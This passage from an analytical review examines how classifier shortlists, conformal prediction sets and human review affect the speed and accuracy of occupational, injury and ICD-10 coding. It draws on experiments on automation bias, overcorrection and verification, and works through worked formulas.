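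A shortlist that contains the right code helps only if the coder picks that code. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) measured what people chose in a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. The three tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal list built with RAPS. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they missed the right answer equally often on the calibration data.

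| Task | Categories | Top-three hit rate | Conformal hit rate | Average conformal length | Accuracy gain over top-three lists, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 20 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks, although the conformal lists contained the right answer slightly less often. On the emotions task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with top-three lists. Conformal lists made people clearly faster only on the names task, and on the emotions task people without help were fastest on average.

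Much of the gain seems to come from lists with a single entry. When the team used a less efficient version of RAPS on the emotions task, the average list length rose from 2.49 to 2.77 and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before at any given list length, but fewer lists had one entry. A coding office that combines a threshold with shortlists has already automated most of the answers that would get a one-code list. Its coders see mainly the longer lists, so they will probably benefit less than the people in the trial.

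The participants were also lay people recruited online, who saw all 10 or 20 categories on the screen whether or not they had a list. They learned the right answer after every choice, which coders normally don't. With hundreds of codes, a coder without a list has to search the index, so a list could save much more time than it did in the trial. It would also have to be longer for the same hit rate. The trial supports the idea that people benefit from short lists for easy cases and longer ones for hard cases, but its figures are weak evidence of how much an expert coder would gain.

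An experiment with 1,000 categories comes closer to the coder's situation. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people each label 16 photographs. One group had no help. Each of the other groups saw either the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a RAPS list with a target hit rate of 95%. Everyone could search the full set of labels. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made the model much less accurate.

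| Photographs | No help | Top one | Top ten | Conformal list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard and distorted, lists averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard and distorted, lists averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, the three kinds of help were almost equally good. Conformal lists did best on hard photographs, including undistorted ones when the list was fairly short. People got 74% right with conformal lists averaging eight labels, compared with 65% with the top ten. But when the lists for undistorted photographs had about 51 labels, accuracy was only 53%. On easy distorted photographs, conformal lists came last, at 80%, compared with 90% for the single top answer.

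On the photographs in the last row of the table, the top ten contained the right label only 20% of the time, and people who saw them did far worse than people with no help. The conformal lists contained it 90% of the time, but finding it among 91 labels was so hard that people who saw these lists did no better than people with no help. A coding office should probably cap the length of its lists and open the ordinary search tool when the conformal list exceeds the cap. The experiment doesn't show where the cap should be, and expert coders, who already know the classification, may cope with longer lists than lay people.

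### May the coder choose a code that is not listed?

Straitouri and colleagues argued that a system should force people to choose from the list. If people can pick an answer outside it, they have to judge when to trust the list, and earlier research had found no reliable way to teach them to do this. With a closed list, the office controls how often the right answer is missing. Lowering this miss rate makes lists longer and the choice harder, so the office can look for the rate at which people get the most answers right, instead of settling on 10% by convention.

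That first paper tested the idea only in simulation. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) followed it with a study in which 2,751 people sorted 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the list, while others could also click "Other" and pick any category. Those restricted to the list were more accurate at every competitive miss rate.

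The researchers' explanation is that, with the "Other" button, people rarely found the right category when the list lacked it, and more often failed to choose it when the list contained it. This explanation is incomplete, because some of those failures were wrong choices from the list, which people could also have made with a closed list. The difference in overall accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation. A newer study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), also favours restriction, though in a very different task. In a wildfire game with 1,600 players, those whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than those playing on their own and over 2% better than the AI. Neither comparison includes players who could override the restriction.

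The case for an escape option is stronger in coding, because coders limited to a closed list will choose a wrong code whenever the right one is missing. If 10% of lists lack the right code, at least 10% of the codes will be wrong, while the US Census Bureau allows its clerks an error rate of only about 6%. With OPERAG's five candidates, the minimum error rate would be about 31%.

Whether an open list is better depends on two rates. Let m be the share of lists that lack the right code and r the share of those in which the coder finds it elsewhere. Let w be the share of the other lists in which the coder leaves the list and goes wrong, but would have chosen correctly from a closed one. The open list gives higher accuracy when

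m·r > (1 − m)·w.

If 10% of lists lack the right code and coders find it in half of those cases, the open list is better unless coders wrongly abandon more than 5.6% of the lists that contain the right code. If 31% of lists lack it, the open list is still better when coders wrongly abandon up to about 22% of the others.

In the photograph study, the classifier was right 84.8% of the time and people on their own 76.0%, so choosing an answer outside the list was usually unwise. But expert coders are often more accurate than the classifier, and they may have information it lacks, such as what an employer makes. Hullman and colleagues note that organisations often keep experts involved because of this extra knowledge. Even Straitouri and colleagues say that experts should be able to switch the restriction off in extreme circumstances. An office could let experts choose a code outside the list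 but require an extra click or a short reason, then measure r and w on a sample of cases with reference codes.

In more recent work, the person suggests candidates first. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person only has to name a set of possible answers, without probabilities, and the AI should keep a right answer that is already there and add one that is missing. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the AI similarly build the set together, so that the AI doesn't remove a right answer. A coder who thought of 3433 would still see it if the classifier gave it a low score. But the coder has to think of candidates for every case, which takes up some of the time that a shortlist should save.

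### Order and probabilities

Offices must also decide whether to sort the list by score and whether to show the scores. The experiments give only indirect evidence on either point. Cresswell and colleagues hid both the ranking and the scores. Zhang and colleagues sorted all their lists but showed scores only with the top one and top ten, so their results don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the list's length.

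They suggest that the scores may explain why the top ten beat the conformal lists on easy distorted photographs, where both almost always contained the right label. People also seem to use the order when they have no scores. Half of the participants who had conformal lists and said they trusted the AI reported concentrating on the first few labels. For the bookkeeper, sorting by score would put the wrong code, 4121, at the top. Sorting by code number would avoid this nudge but discard useful information in the many cases where the top code is right. An office could find out which order works better by randomising it for a few thousand cases.

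Showing probabilities in a shortlist lets the coder distinguish a code scored 0.55 from one scored 0.16, which a bare list does not. Hullman and colleagues note that a calibrated probability has an obvious use in a decision, while there is no single best way to choose from a set. But the probabilities need to be calibrated, and they reflect only the information given to the classifier, so a coder who knows more about the employer should sometimes reject a code scored 0.90.

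Stating the hit rate of the list is also risky. The screens in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues showed people a 92% probability that the answer was among those listed. That figure is correct on average but not for every list, and it may be far too high for vague answers. An office that wants to show a figure should measure the hit rate separately for short and long lists.

Definitions and example job titles next to each code are probably a safer addition. In the experiment with 1,000 labels, people could hover over a label to see a typical picture, and about 14% mentioned this helped. They could also click on a label to see its neighbours in the hierarchy. In ISCO-88, a similar link would take a coder from 3433 to 3439 but not to 4121, which is in a different major group. Links between codes that coders often confuse would be more useful here than links based on the official hierarchy.

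### When the best list leaves out the likeliest code

A conformal list always takes codes from the top of the classifier's ranking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that people don't always choose most accurately from such a list. In its example, three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the first is right, the person picks each of the three equally often. If the second or third is right, the person picks it 60% of the time and the first 40% of the time, but never confuses the second with the third.

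With all three labels on the list, the person is right with probability 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.49. Without the first label, the person always chooses correctly between the other two, which raises the probability to 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The most accurate list therefore leaves out the most likely label, which no conformal list based on the classifier's ranking can do while keeping the other two.

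Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, so the paper proposes a greedy method that adds one label at a time and keeps the combination with the highest expected accuracy. The method needs a table of how often people confuse each label with every other label. On the noisiest set of photographs, simulated people were 87.4% accurate with its lists, against 86.0% with the best conformal lists and 60.3% without help. The two methods tied on the least noisy set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* describes the greedy lists as having improved human accuracy, but the tests simulated people's choices from real confusion rates, and the method had access to the exact model that generated those choices.

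An office would have trouble using this method. A confusion table for 436 codes has about 190,000 cells, most of which would be empty even after years of double coding. The method also assumes a closed list, so everyone whose correct code is left off the list gets a wrong one. It could produce a few more correct codes overall but undercount an entire occupation.

In one of the paper's simulations, the greedy lists contained both the right label and the label most commonly confused with it only a third to a half as often as the conformal lists did. For the bookkeeper, a greedy list might drop either 4121 or 3433. The coder could then no longer confuse the two codes, but the classifier would have made the choice that the office wanted a person to make.

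## Do shortlists make expert coders faster or more accurate?

At least four studies have tested a classifier's suggestions with professional coders, unlike the photograph experiments, whose participants were not trained coders. Suggestions clearly saved time in two of the four studies, saved time only on long texts in a third, and made no difference to time in the fourth. Coders with suggestions also matched slightly more of the reference codes in all four, but each study has a flaw that could explain part of that gain.

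### How much time coders saved

The most careful timing comes from a French study, *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025), which tested OPERAS, a forerunner of OPERAG. Five expert coders, with six months to 15 years of experience, each coded one set of 326 job descriptions in a spreadsheet and another set of 326 in OPERAS. Every description needed an occupation code and an industry code. For each code, OPERAS offered three suggestions in a drop-down menu, with an estimated chance that each was correct, and coders could enter a different code if they disagreed. They were used to looking up codes in CAPS, a web application, but had never worked with a classifier's suggestions.

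The researchers used two sets of descriptions because coders who saw the same set twice would have remembered their answers. They paired the descriptions across the sets by occupation code, and an expert who took no part in the coding checked that the two descriptions in each pair were equally hard to code. Two coders started with the spreadsheet and three with OPERAS, so practice and fatigue were unlikely to favour one method.

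The median time per description was 38.0 seconds with OPERAS and 60.6 seconds without it. All five coders were faster, with individual medians falling by between 12 and 34 seconds. But an office pays for the total time, which depends on the mean. The mean fell by 25%, from 83.5 to 62.9 seconds, compared with 37% for the median. For a set of 326 descriptions, that saves about 1.9 hours out of 7.6.

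Only 74% of the records had usable times, because parts of the screen recordings that the researchers used to check the times were missing or corrupt. This probably matters little, since the losses were not concentrated in any part of the sets and the complete, uncorrected times led to similar conclusions. The small number of coders is a bigger limitation. Five people are enough to show that the tool can help, but too few to estimate how much an average coder would gain.

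*Application of a Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Tool* (Catchpoole, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) reports a much smaller saving at an injury surveillance unit in Queensland, Australia. The unit's coders read short emergency-department notes and fill in fields such as the cause of the injury and the object involved. In March 2020 the unit began showing them a classifier's suggestions for fields that nurses had left empty, apparently one code per field rather than a list. The median time per record fell from 41 seconds in February to 37 in March. Catchpoole and colleagues calculate that a coder who completes 400 records in five hours could complete about 80 more with the tool. But a coder working at that rate spends 45 seconds on each record, and saving four seconds per record would leave time for only about 40 more.

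Hospital coders assign codes from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) to discharge summaries, and one summary can need several codes. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) tested Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for each text. Fifteen participants from Norway and Sweden, most with more than five years of coding experience, each coded 20 Swedish summaries from a gastrointestinal department. They coded ten long summaries first, averaging 307 words, then ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine participants had suggestions only for the short summaries, and the other six only for the long ones.

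On the long notes, the median time was 270 seconds without suggestions and 121.5 seconds with them. Chomutare and colleagues estimated the typical difference at 123 seconds, or 46%. On the short notes, participants with suggestions were slightly slower, at 119 seconds compared with 101.5, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Suggestions appeared to save time on long notes but not on short ones. However, six of the nine people who coded the long notes unaided were Norwegians reading Swedish, compared with one of the six in the other group. If the first group was slower regardless of suggestions, the trial exaggerates the saving on long notes and hides a saving on short ones.

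As a rough calculation, suppose the first group takes g times as long as the second on any note, and suggestions multiply the time by t, whatever the note's length. The long notes then give g/t = 270/121.5 = 2.22, and the short notes give g × t = 119/101.5 = 1.17, so g = 1.61 and t = 0.73. A tool that saves 27% of the time on every note would therefore produce the same four medians if the first group took 61% longer. That is a large gap between two groups of professionals, so note length may well matter too, but the trial can't separate the two explanations. Its statistical tests also treated the 300 coded notes as independent, although only 15 people did the coding, which makes the result for long notes look more certain than it is.

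*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports no time saving among eight hospital coders in Taiwan. Both members of each pair of coders coded the same ten cases without help, and later another five with the classifier's codes in front of them. The median of the coders' average times was 5 minutes 39 seconds without the codes and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. Five coders became faster and three became slower.

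### What suggestions can speed up

Suggestions mostly replace the coder's search for candidate codes. Suppose that a search takes s seconds, that checking each of k suggestions takes v seconds, and that the list contains the right code with probability h. If the coder searches only when the list lacks the right code, the time falls from s to kv + (1 − h)s, so suggestions save time when

k·v < h·s.

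In an invented example, a coder takes 4 seconds to check each of five suggestions and 30 seconds to search for a code, and the list contains the right code 80% of the time. Checking the list takes 20 seconds and avoids an average of 24 seconds of searching, so it saves only 4 seconds. A coder who already knows the code and can enter it in 5 seconds loses 16 seconds by reading the list first. The same list can therefore help a coder with an unusual job title and slow them down on a familiar one, such as "primary school teacher".

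The French task required a lot of searching but little reading. In the health study that supplied the job descriptions, half of the occupation answers had at most two words, while the coders had to choose among about 500 occupations and 700 industries. In Queensland, coders often knew the common codes by heart. They also had to code other fields, such as the place of injury and the body part, without any suggestions, so even a perfect classifier could have removed only some of the work.

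The Taiwanese coders had to read patients' records, which takes just as long when the codes are already on the screen. In a questionnaire, they estimated that they usually spend 20 to 40 minutes on a case. That is several times the time recorded in the experiment, so the experiment may have left out part of their normal work.

By this reasoning, suggestions should save a smaller share of the time on long notes, because more of that time is spent reading. The Scandinavian result suggests the opposite. If the effect is real, participants with suggestions probably read less, perhaps by looking for evidence of the suggested diagnoses and skipping the rest. This could save time, but could also make them miss a diagnosis that the classifier had missed. The trial found no sign of this harm but was too small to rule it out.

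Coders' habits also limited the time saved in France. OPERAS shows the index entry for a suggested code when the coder hovers over it, but some coders still looked entries up by hand. All five checked every suggestion, even those with very high confidence scores. Langezaal and colleagues expect coding to speed up as coders come to trust the system. It probably would, but partly because coders would check less, and automation bias could then let more wrong codes through.

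Suggestions also have to be accurate, and they can be less accurate in use than in published tests. In earlier tests, OPERAS got 69% of French occupation codes and 79% of industry codes right. In the trial, coders corrected between 34% and 44% of the occupation codes and between 45% and 57% of the industry codes. The developers had excluded from the earlier tests every description that human coders could not code in full, which left only 44% of the original industry records. The trial kept many of these descriptions, as an office would have to, which probably explains the gap between the test and trial results for industries.

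None of the four studies used a current language model. OPERAS combined many decision trees, the Queensland classifier used two simple statistical methods, and the two hospital systems used early language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Better suggestions would raise h and so save more search time, but they would not reduce the time coders spend reading discharge summaries.

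### An estimate made without timing anyone

Before the French trial, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues estimated that OPERAS would reduce coders' workload by at least 19.7% to 55.7%, depending on the classification (*Artificial intelligence exceeds humans in epidemiological job coding*, 2023). They multiplied the share of test cases with a confidence score above 95% by the accuracy of those cases. This gave 57.4% × 97.0% = 55.7% for French industry codes and 43.1% × 94.5% = 40.7% for French occupation codes. The lowest figure was for the 1968 edition of the international occupation classification, for which the developers had only about 12,000 usable job descriptions.

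This estimate is for automatic coding above a threshold, not for shortlists. OPERAS offers both, but none of the five coders in the trial turned on automatic coding, so the trial did not test the estimate.

It also assumes that every case takes equally long, but the cases a classifier codes with high confidence are probably quick for people too. In the trial, the fastest quarter of the manually coded descriptions took at most 27 seconds each. Since the mean was 83.5 seconds, that quarter took up no more than 0.25 × 27/83.5 = 8% of the coders' time. If a classifier automated exactly those descriptions, coders would have 25% fewer cases but at most 8% less work. The classifier's high-confidence cases won't match the coders' quickest ones exactly, so the real saving would lie between 8% and 25%. An office should time its coders on the cases above the threshold before it plans staff cuts.

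### Did coders choose more of the right codes?

All the main accuracy comparisons favour suggestions:

| Study | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, detailed occupation codes | average kappa with reference codes | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Scandinavia, long notes | share correct | 62% | 67% |
| Scandinavia, short notes | share correct | 60% | 70% |
| Taiwan | median F1 score | 0.832 | 0.922 |
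| Queensland, cause of injury | share correct | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| Queensland, object involved | share correct | 90.0% | 93.4% |

The F1 score suits hospital coding because a case can have several correct codes. It combines precision, the share of assigned codes that are correct, with recall, the share of correct codes that the coder found: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a case has five correct codes and a coder assigns four, of which three are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the F1 score is 0.67.

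The Taiwanese gain is the only statistically significant one in the hospital studies. Six of the eight coders improved. The weakest went from 0.652 to 0.892, while the best fell from 0.980 to 0.951. Suggestions may help weak coders most, but very low and very high scores on ten cases tend to move towards the average on the next five even without suggestions. The coders also did all the unaided cases first, and the aided cases were different, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain.

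Still, copying the classifier's suggestions is unlikely to explain the gain. The classifier's own F1 score was only 0.715 at the hospital where Chen and colleagues trained it, well below the coders' unaided score. If the gain is real, the coders must have rejected many wrong suggestions and used others to find codes they would have missed. A list is well suited to catching such omissions because recognising a forgotten secondary diagnosis is easier than remembering it.

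In the Scandinavian trial, neither accuracy gain was statistically significant. Pooling the two sets of notes gives a fairer comparison, because each participant then contributes ten notes with suggestions and ten without, which largely cancels out the difference between the groups. Participants coded 103 of 150 notes correctly with suggestions (69%) and 92 of 150 without (61%). A gain of seven percentage points would be valuable, but this one could still be due to chance. A trial would need roughly 660 notes in each condition to detect a gain of that size reliably, more than four times as many as this one had. The reference codes also came mainly from a single senior coder, and all the notes concerned one group of diseases, so participants had a much narrower choice of codes than they would in a whole hospital.

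The Queensland study has far more records, but its comparison is less fair. The March figures cover only the fields that the classifier coded, while the February figures cover all records, including those where a nurse had already entered a code. For the cause of injury, the March figures cover only 820 of 1,506 records. The problem is much smaller for the object involved, because nurses almost never filled in that field, so its gain of 3.4 percentage points is more believable.

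The two experts who set the reference codes could see the classifier's codes but not the coders'. If a plausible but wrong suggestion convinced both a coder and the experts, the study counted it as correct. February's coders worked without suggestions, so this would make suggestions appear to improve accuracy more than they did.

An average gain can also hide losses in rare categories. For falls, the coders' accuracy rose from 93.0% to 99.1%. For threats to breathing, such as choking, they coded all 11 cases correctly in February but only 8 of 13 in March. In at least four of those 13 cases, the coder recorded the same wrong code as the classifier. For machinery, accuracy fell from 35 of 39 to 3 of 5. These numbers are too small to be conclusive on their own, but classifiers have few past examples of rare injuries to learn from. A surveillance unit meant partly to spot unusual hazards should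 check the rare categories separately before it accepts a better average.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy

Langezaal and colleagues emphasise agreement between coders more than accuracy. They report that kappa for detailed occupation codes rose from 0.56–0.61 with manual coding to 0.61–0.70 with OPERAS. They argue that higher agreement leads to more stable and accurate results. It does make results more stable, but coders who see the same suggestions can agree more often without becoming more accurate.

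Suppose two coders each code 60 of 100 jobs correctly. On 20 of these jobs, they would normally agree 10 times. If both instead copy the classifier's top suggestion for all 20, and 12 of the suggestions are correct, the same 60% as the coders, then their accuracy doesn't change. But they now agree on all 20, which raises their overall agreement by 10 percentage points. For example, two coders who both accept 4121 for the bookkeeper agree on the wrong code.

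The French trial allows a check, because the researchers also compared each coder with reference codes that other experts had assigned by hand. The published range of 0.61–0.70 mixes the two kinds of comparison. Separating them gives these figures for detailed occupation codes:

| Comparison | Manual | OPERAS | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two coders with each other (four pairs) | 0.56–0.61 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.09 |
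| A coder with the reference codes (five coders) | 0.57–0.60 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.05 |

Agreement between coders (first row) rose about twice as much as agreement with the reference codes (second row), so the first row alone would overstate the improvement roughly twofold. About five more codes per 100 jobs matched the reference codes.

The industry codes show the opposite pattern, with average agreement rising by 0.03 between coders and by 0.05 with the reference codes. But the two sets of jobs were probably not equally hard to code by industry, because the researchers had matched them by occupation. Two coders used OPERAS on one set, and the other three used it on the other set. At the broadest industry level, the first two matched the reference codes less well with OPERAS, by 0.05 and 0.07, while the other three matched them better, by 0.04 to 0.09. This is what would happen if one set were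 easier. Giving the two groups equal weight removes most of that effect and leaves almost no gain at the broadest level, but a gain of about 0.05 at the most detailed level.

The results for occupations are similar, with an average gain of only 0.02 at the broadest level. OPERAS seems to have helped coders choose between closely related codes much more than it helped them find the right broad group. An office that publishes only broad tables would save time with such a tool but would probably gain little accuracy.

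Even the gain in agreement with the reference codes may be overstated. Those codes come from CONSTANCES, the French health study whose coded answers also trained the classifier, so OPERAS learned the habits of the CONSTANCES coders. If they always put a certain vague job title in one of two defensible codes, OPERAS will suggest that code, and a coder who accepts it will match the reference more often without being any more correct. Some of the 652 job descriptions in the trial may also have been in the classifier's training data.

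Langezaal and colleagues give two reasons to think wrong suggestions did not influence the coders. The coders corrected at least a third of the occupation codes, and the distribution of codes at the second level was about the same with and without OPERAS. But a coder can correct 34 wrong suggestions and still accept another five. Similar distributions are also weak evidence, because a case wrongly moved from A to B cancels out one wrongly moved from B to A, and errors in the last digit don't show up at the second level.

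The title of the 2023 paper claims that artificial intelligence exceeds humans, but this claim has a related weakness. At the fourth level, kappa was 0.57 to 0.78 between the classifiers and their reference codes, and 0.40 to 0.56 between human coders in two German studies. The classifiers were reproducing codes from the same source they had learned from, while the German coders worked on a different set of answers and partly for different agencies. A fair comparison would give classifiers and coders the same new answers and score them against codes from experts who had not seen the classifier's suggestions or the coders' choices.

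### An experiment with no published results

Coders could also choose a code before seeing the suggestions. The office would then have each coder's independent choice and could count how often the suggestions changed a wrong code to a right one, or a right one to a wrong one. This would lose most of the time saving, because the coder would already have searched for a code, but an office could do it for a small sample of cases.

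The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) planned an experiment, described in *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015), to compare showing coders suggestions before and after they make their own choice. The Bureau was considering suggestions for the coders of its workplace injury survey, whose accuracy ranged from 54% to 82%. Participants would read 24 fictional injury reports and choose each worker's job title from ten options. Most would see three suggested titles, either before or after choosing. The Bureau would tell some of them that the program making the suggestions was highly accurate and others that it could make mistakes. Some would see a probability next to each suggestion, some a ranking and some neither.

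In half of the cases, the probabilities or ranks would point to an implausible job title, to test whether people followed the computer against their own judgement. In half, the three titles would be close alternatives, such as electrician, electrical equipment assembler and electrical engineer. Participants would not see the worker's duties for the last 12 reports. The design would have covered several choices that the studies of working coders leave open, including whether to show probabilities.

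BLS does not appear to have published any results. They would have been hard to apply to expert coders anyway, because the plan was to recruit 1,260 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Kaplan explains that there were too few real coders for a large experiment, and that a bad first impression might permanently put them off using suggestions. The three suggestions also always included the correct title, so the experiment could not have shown what people do when it is missing.

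The Bureau went ahead with classifiers anyway. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, the Bureau first used the computer's codes only for review, then let the computer assign a growing share of the survey's codes automatically.

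## Do reviewers correct the classifier's mistakes without spoiling its right answers?

A coder who reviews a classifier's code can err by accepting a wrong code (undercorrection) or rejecting a right one (overcorrection). Statistical offices knew about undercorrection long before they had classifiers, because they had people check each other's codes.

### Checking another coder's work

In dependent verification, a verifier sees the code a first coder assigned and keeps or changes it. Statistics Sweden used this method in the 1965 census more or less as a matter of course. In 1967, after hearing doubts about the method from the US Census Bureau, the office tested how well the verification had worked. This was the evaluation in which three skilled coders supplied the reference codes.

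The first coders, Lyberg reports, had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases on a person's relationship to the head of household, which is easy to code. After verification 9 errors remained, a reduction of 53%. On industry, they had made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained, a reduction of only 34%. In general,

remaining error = incoming error × (1 − share caught),

which for industry gives 14.6% × (1 − 0.34) = 9.6%.

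The share of errors caught is a net figure here, since verifiers who corrected 35 industry codes and spoiled 8 would also have lowered the error count by 27. Lyberg thought the comparison probably made verification look worse than it was, because a code counted as an error even if one of the three experts had also chosen it. But later results were no better. Statistics Sweden often assumed that verifiers miss half of all errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which verifiers missed at least half.

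The formula implies that the better coders should code first and the weaker ones should verify, if both groups catch the same share of errors. Offices usually do the reverse. Suppose one group gets 10% of cases wrong, another gets 20% wrong, and both catch half of the errors they review. The final error rate is 20% × 0.5 = 10% when the weaker group codes first, and 10% × 0.5 = 5% when the better group does. Planners suggested putting the best coders first in both the 1965 and 1970 Swedish censuses, but managers resisted.

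By the same logic, a classifier that is more accurate than the coders should code first, and the coders should check its codes. But Lyberg's example assumes that weaker verifiers catch as many errors as better ones and never spoil a right code. If the 20% group spoiled 6% of the right codes, it would add 5.4 percentage points of errors (0.9 × 6%) and remove only 5.

Independent verification removes the temptation to agree by having two or more coders code the same case without seeing each other's work. The majority's code goes into the data. The 1960 US census used three coders per case. In 1970, both the US and Sweden used a third coder only if the first two disagreed, since a third vote can't overturn an agreement.

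Independent verification is more reliable than dependent verification but much more expensive. Dependent verification in 1965 cost a little over a fifth as much as the original coding, whereas a second coder working from scratch costs about as much as the first. Sweden couldn't afford independent verification for the whole of its 1970 census. Independent verification also misses errors that the coders share. In one series of tests that Lyberg cites, an expert judged 0.7% to 1.8% of the occupation codes on which the coders agreed to be wrong.

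### How much overcorrection is too much?

Let e be the classifier's error rate on the cases under review, c the share of its wrong codes that the reviewer replaces with right ones, and o the share of its right codes that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Accuracy after review is (1 − e)(1 − o) + e·c, which is higher than the classifier's own accuracy only when

e·c > (1 − e)·o.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses the same balance for yes-or-no medical judgements, where anyone who spots an error also knows the right answer. A coder who spots an error must still choose from hundreds of codes and may pick another wrong one, so c is smaller than the share of errors the coder notices.

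For a reviewer who repairs half of the wrong codes, the limits are:

| Classifier's error rate | Overcorrection above which review lowers accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |

The more accurate a classifier is, the smaller the share of its right answers that reviewers can spoil before they do more harm than good. About 6% of the codes that the US Census Bureau's language model assigns automatically are wrong. If clerks reviewed all of these codes and corrected half of the errors, they would still lower overall accuracy by spoiling more than 3.2% of the right codes.

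### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, the survey researchers Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on both kinds of mistake. They took their hypotheses from the work on dependent verification and recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a given year and type of emission, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

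The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The first three figures each participant saw were either all right or all wrong. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance only on the last seven tables, which contained four wrong figures and three right ones.

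People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but spoiled fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. That small advantage disappeared in a regression that controlled for other differences between participants, so the extra effort seems to have changed the mix of mistakes but not the total. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop* reports the fewer corrections and the additional missed errors, but not that accuracy didn't fall.

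The effect may be larger in coding, because a coder who rejects a single suggested code may have to search the index, whereas participants could copy the right value from a table on the same screen. A shortlist that includes the right code makes it easier to reject a wrong one, because the coder can click on the right code instead.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a clear difference, but attitudes to AI did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics accepted fewer wrong figures than those with favourable views but spoiled more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Scepticism helped because four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra corrections could easily introduce more errors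 than they removed, so this result isn't a reason for an office to recruit sceptics.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emission type, but only 31% of those that broke a definition in the instructions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of people recognised that the figure for BlackBerry, the phone maker, was right, which took specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity.

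These results let us roughly estimate how often participants caught wrong figures and accepted right ones. If the four wrong figures were a slip, a wrong year, a wrong emission type and a broken rule, participants caught about 67% of them on average. To reach an overall accuracy of about 67%, they must also have accepted about 67% of the right figures. Most of the right figures they rejected were BlackBerry's, and on the other two tables they accepted about 90%. Even rejecting 10% of right answers would do more harm than good with an accurate classifier. In 100 cases with 10 errors, reviewers who caught 67% of the errors and rejected 10% of the right codes would correct at most 7 codes and spoil 9. People probably reject less when errors are rare, but then they may also miss more of them.

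The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

### Do experts do better?

An expert coder knows the rules, so the 31% is probably far too low for experts. But expertise doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion more than its accuracy warrants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong advice. The wrong advice misled more experienced radiologists less often, but it still misled them.

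*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts with a real AI system that made realistic errors. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. The experts were more accurate on average with the AI, but in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

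The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher. But some experts might have changed their minds without the AI too, since experts often contradict themselves, as Lyberg's coders did, and no group made two unaided estimates for comparison.

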